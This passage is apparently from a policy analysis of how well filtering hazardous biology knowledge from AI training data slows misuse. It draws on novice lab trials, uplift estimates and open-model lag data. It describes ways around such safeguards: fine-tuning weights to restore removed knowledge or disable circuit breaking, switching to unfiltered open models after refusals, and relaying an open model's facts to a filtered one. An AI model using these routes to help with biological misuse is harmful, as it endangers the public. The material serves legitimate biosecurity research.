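|---|---|---|---|---|---|
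| No model | 70% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Unfiltered model | 90% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Filtered model, with search replacing most of the lost facts | 85% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Filtered model that helps less with faults | 90% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Filtered model that helps less with planning and faults | 90% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 5.6% |

Filtering out facts that the novice can mostly find by searching hardly changes the chance of finishing. A filter that halves the chance of fixing faults also halves the chance of finishing, no matter how hard the other steps are. A filter that weakens the model's help with both planning and fixing faults removes about four-fifths of what the unfiltered model added to the chance of finishing.

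Removal cannot push the novice's chance of success below 2.8%, because the novice has that chance without any model. This limit matters more for people who need less help. Suppose an expert would succeed 43% of the time alone and 55% of the time with an unfiltered model. Even if removal made the model useless to the expert, the expert's chance of success would fall by only about a fifth. If removal made the model useless to the novice, the novice's chance would fall by more than four-fifths.

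The example allows one attempt at each step, but people can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a step takes 1/p attempts on average. Cutting the chance of success from 50% to 25% raises the average from two attempts to four. If an attempt takes a week, the filter adds two weeks. If it takes two months and costs $10,000, the filter adds four months and $20,000. Removal therefore adds little delay or cost to a task such as testing a program for flaws, where a failed attempt takes seconds. It adds much more where attempts are slow or expensive, or where people cannot tell which step went wrong.

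### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on how much a model helps a novice with physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that mimic how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself.

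The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols or technical help. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

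The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with models did so, compared with five without models. The table combines this result with the success rates for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial.

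| Task | Models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of the differences after the warm-up was statistically significant. But among people who attended nearly every session, model users did significantly better at growing cells (79.7% against 62.5%). Model users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average, so removal that made the models useless could have delayed them by roughly that long.

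After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that the language models made success less likely.

The trial also shows a weakness in the four-step example. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives about 2% for people with models and 1% for people without, well below the observed 5.2% and 6.6%. One reason is that participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the multiplication counts some failures twice. Some participants were probably also better at every task, so a few able novices can have a much higher chance of finishing than the product of the average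 success rates.

### What small uplift implies for removal

If a model adds little to a person's chance of success, removing its knowledge protects little. Expressed as a ratio, uplift is the chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it. The largest share of successes that removal could prevent is then

1 − (1 ÷ uplift)

For an uplift of 1.42, this limit is about 30%. At the top of the trial's interval, 2.62, it is about 62%. If the true uplift is 1 or less, removal would prevent nothing. An actual filter would usually prevent less than these limits, because a model without the hazardous facts can still help in other ways.

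The trial is only weak evidence that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The researchers also found signs of partial progress, with a larger share of model users than internet users reaching 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

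The real project would be harder than the trial in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA work. But a determined person might work for longer than 39 half-day sessions, with better models and more practice using them, so the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Larger effects on written tasks

Novices have gained much more from models on tasks they can do at a computer. In a study of eight sets of biology problems, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). If removal eliminated that advantage, it would prevent about 76% of the correct answers from novices with models. Anthropic's earlier tests with novices also found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but some previous studies had only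 eight to ten participants.

In the same study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people may gain more as they learn to use models well. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Refusals seem to have done little to hinder these tasks, so there is more room for removal to help.

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two studies is that hands-on work held novices back. Participants in the laboratory trial had to learn techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, removing text from a model's training data would do little to raise that barrier, and the videos would still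 be available.

But the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although their users requested materials sooner, they didn't choose the right ones more often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

A later analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In the paper's example, the older model chose the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model got both right. Knowledge that did little harm in a 2025 model because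 it was mixed with errors might do more harm in a later model, and removing it would then give more protection. A new trial would have to test whether better advice leads to more successful experiments.

Some biologists doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without a model learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But far fewer assembled DNA or produced a virus.

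Laboratory work is only one of the things an attacker needs, so even a large effect in the laboratory might have a smaller effect on the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Removing all of that uplift would prevent 80% of the successes in the laboratory but, on their estimate, only halve the likelihood of an outbreak. These are judgements about a hypothetical result.

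### The price of good training data

Someone with a model's weights can restore removed knowledge by fine-tuning, which requires computing power and suitable text. The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect data to be an attacker's main obstacle. They had a ready-made collection of papers from the WMDP project, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. They think truly hazardous material may be much harder to assemble than WMDP's proxy material.

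The $200,000 figure is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay. It covers papers and thousands of exam questions in three subjects, but an attacker doesn't need the questions and may need papers on only part of one subject. Finding published papers may also be fairly easy. The Deep Ignorance filter sorted the whole training collection in about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the same kind of program can be used to collect documents instead of discarding them. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter removed.

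Money is more likely to matter when the useful text is unpublished, or when only an expert can tell which of several conflicting papers is right. A novice would struggle to judge them, but a well-funded group could hire an expert. The cost of retraining falls mainly on whoever does it first, because others may be able to download the retrained model.

Nobody has measured how the effort spent collecting data affects how much knowledge fine-tuning restores, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens an attacker would need, but tokens of random medical text and carefully chosen text may differ greatly in cost and value. Researchers could give several teams different budgets to collect text on a harmless subject, fine-tune the same filtered model on each collection, and compare the scores with the money and hours spent. They would also have to test whether people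 using the retrained models succeed at practical tasks.

### Switching to an unfiltered model

Partial removal adds no delay or cost for a user who can switch to an equally good model that still has the knowledge. A user with a choice of models faces only the delay and cost that remain with the most helpful one. If nine developers filter their data and a tenth publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, the filtering doesn't slow anyone who knows about the unfiltered model.

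Some biologists already switch models when one refuses. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how a common technique removes human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An expert colleague gave the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85% each, and the older Claude Opus 5 75%. DeepSeek's answer took under four minutes and cost five cents. This test covered one question with one judge, and it involved a refusal rather than removed knowledge, but a user whose usual model lacks a fact can switch just as easily.

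Open-weight models also tend to catch up with closed ones quickly. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

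The lag may differ for hazardous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model. The general index does not measure how far open models lag in virology, where some already outscore experts on written tests.

A user can also combine the two kinds of model by asking an unfiltered open model for the missing facts and pasting its answer into a stronger filtered model, which then does the reasoning. This would work less well if the open model's facts were unreliable, or if the company hosting the stronger model scanned the prompt. Still, an open model can undo some of the friction before it matches the filtered model's general ability.

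Supporters of removal can reply that a delay is still useful if every company at the frontier filters its models. Each new level of ability would then reach the public without the hazardous knowledge, and an unfiltered open model at that level would follow about four months later. Governments and companies could use those months to test what the stronger models can do and prepare for open models that can do the same. Companies that make DNA, for example, could improve their screening of orders. But hosted models already have classifiers and identity checks, so filtering them might add only a little to this delay.

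The delay could be longer if the developers of leading open models also filtered their training data. It would then last until someone trained an unfiltered model of similar ability, which is very expensive, or restored the knowledge to a filtered one. Restoring it is far cheaper, so the delay would depend largely on how hard it is to obtain good data. Developers cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, so an agreement to filter would help only with abilities those models lack.

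Developers have begun to cooperate on biosecurity, but their cooperation so far would not produce this delay. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom, and that Google DeepMind will work closely with it. The lab's aims include keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but joint research falls well short of an agreement to filter training data. Such an agreement would also have to include the companies behind open models such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek and GLM.

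### Whom removal slows

If novices have no equally capable unfiltered model to switch to, removal should slow them most, because they depend on a model to tell them what they need. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio contrasts getting a complete answer to a typed question with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

The table below assumes that the user cannot switch models. "Good" evidence comes from direct comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models, nearly all of them small. "Weak" evidence is indirect or rests mainly on reasoning. The last column applies to someone who can modify a downloaded model.

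| Route to the missing knowledge | Novice using a hosted model | Expert using a hosted model | Person with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Removal slows novices who do not know which document to paste in. Weak evidence. | It hardly slows experts who have the right paper. Good evidence. | It hardly slows anyone with the right paper, and fine-tuning can disable circuit breaking. Good evidence. |
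| Search | It probably slows novices who need the model to choose queries and judge sources. Weak evidence. | It probably adds little, because experts know what to search for. Weak evidence. | It probably adds little, because the user can attach any search tool and have an unfiltered model direct it. Weak evidence. |
| Inference | It slows novices most when the fact comes from experiments, and least when it follows from code or mathematics. Weak evidence. | The pattern is the same, but experts can do some of the reasoning or run an experiment. Weak evidence. | The limits on inference are the same, but no company can monitor or interrupt the model's reasoning. Weak evidence. |
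| Fine-tuning | Novices cannot retrain the model unless the company offers this service. | Experts face the same restriction. | Most unlearning adds little friction. Filtering adds more, especially if good data is scarce. Good evidence on the amount of training needed, weak evidence on the cost of data. |
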